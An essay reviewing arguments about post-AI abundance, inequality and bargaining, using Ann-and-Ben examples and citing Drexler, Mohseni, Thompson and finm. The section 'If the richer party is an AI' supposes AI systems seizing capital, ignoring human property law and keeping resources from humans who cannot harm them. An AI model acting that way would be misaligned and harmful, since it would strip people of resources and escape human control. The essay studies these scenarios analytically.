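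Growth cannot raise everyone's rank, because only one person can be richest. Drexler accepts that concern for status limits how far abundance can align people's goals, though he thinks high living standards for all would help. He is more troubled by the desire for power over others. In his talk, he said that people object to others being very rich because the rich tend to use their wealth at other people's expense. Zvi considers this the good argument against extreme inequality. If Ann and Ben each spend 1% of their wealth on influencing elections, she outspends him nine to one both before and after the growth.

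Drexler answers that security need not depend on equal resources. He thinks people could build systems that are strong in defence and useless for attack, so that one party's wealth would not endanger another. His conclusion depends heavily on this claim, which his 2024 article states but does not develop. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a guide for people new to his work, lists questions he leaves underexplored, including how economic concentration will develop.

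Trammell and Patel are hopeful that democracy can survive without valuable human labour. They argue that real power may come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that this ability could remain widespread. A reader objected that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that a state with reason to fear its citizens would want fewer of them. The objection is strong, because Ben's threat is useful to him only if preventing it would take at least as much of Ann's resources as sharing would.

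### If the richer party is an AI

Zvi and several of Trammell and Patel's readers doubt that humans would keep the capital. AI systems might end up owning it, or might ignore human property law. An AI would then be in Ann's position in the example, and humans would be in Ben's.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models how humans and a more capable AI would divide resources. It distinguishes how well off humans were before AI from how well off they would be if bargaining with it failed. Suppose Ben has 10 units before a powerful newcomer arrives. If they reach no agreement, the newcomer outbids him for land and energy and he is left with 6, which is his disagreement point. He will then accept an offer of 7. The bargain is a Pareto improvement on the disagreement point, but Ben is still worse off than if they had never met.

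In the model, an AI that cares nothing for humans gives up resources only if it needs something humans supply or if humans can harm it. If humans couldn't harm it and it could produce 95% as much without their help, it would give up at most 5% of the resources to keep that help, and if it could produce just as much without them, it would give them nothing.

Abundance reduces the share of resources humans need. In the formula Mohseni uses for his calculations, if AI makes resources a thousand times as productive in human hands, 0.1% of them is enough to keep humans as well off as before. But an independent AI that does not care about humans still loses by giving up that 0.1%, unless humans could otherwise reduce its output by more than 0.1%. Mohseni agrees that growth lets a small share of resources satisfy humans, and growth can also reduce how much an AI must care about humans to give them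 that share. However, if the AI's goals are insatiable and it keeps finding more uses for each unit of resources, the care required approaches perfect alignment with human interests.

Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that AI systems will need humans less as they become more capable. He also accepts that an AI that can get what it wants without touching people's resources would leave them no worse off. Thompson (2025) is more optimistic about a purely acquisitive superintelligence, suggesting that it might restrain itself because people could flee to a rival AI, because it wanted a share of their future output, or because they could withhold that output. Humans fare worse in each successive case, and the last two require them to produce something the AI wants.

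People would also have unequal bargaining power. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from several identical groups, competition leaves each group with only what it would get without a deal. People who control something scarce, such as advanced chips, can hold out for more. If Ann owns the chips and Ben offers ordinary labour, she may gain from the bargain while he ends up worse off than before AI.

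### Agreeing before anyone knows who wins

The best time to agree on shares may be before the growth happens. finm (2026), in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, compares such agreements to insurance, which a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from only while neither knows whether lightning will strike the house. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of ending up with 99,990 units or with 10. With logarithmic welfare, that gamble is worth about the same as 1,000 units for certain, so both should prefer an agreement to take 50,000 each. After the outcome is known, the country with 99,990 units would be worse off if it shared them.

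Mohseni likewise recommends binding AI systems to future terms while people can still halt the move to more independent systems. The usual objection to early agreements is that people will understand more later and could regret what they agreed to. That objection seems weaker against an agreement to share the gains equally, which lets each side decide how to use its share, than against one that fixes how everyone must live.

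Such a deal appeals to Ann only if she is unsure of winning. If she already owns the leading AI company and Ben has no stake in any AI company, he has little to offer in exchange for a promise of half.
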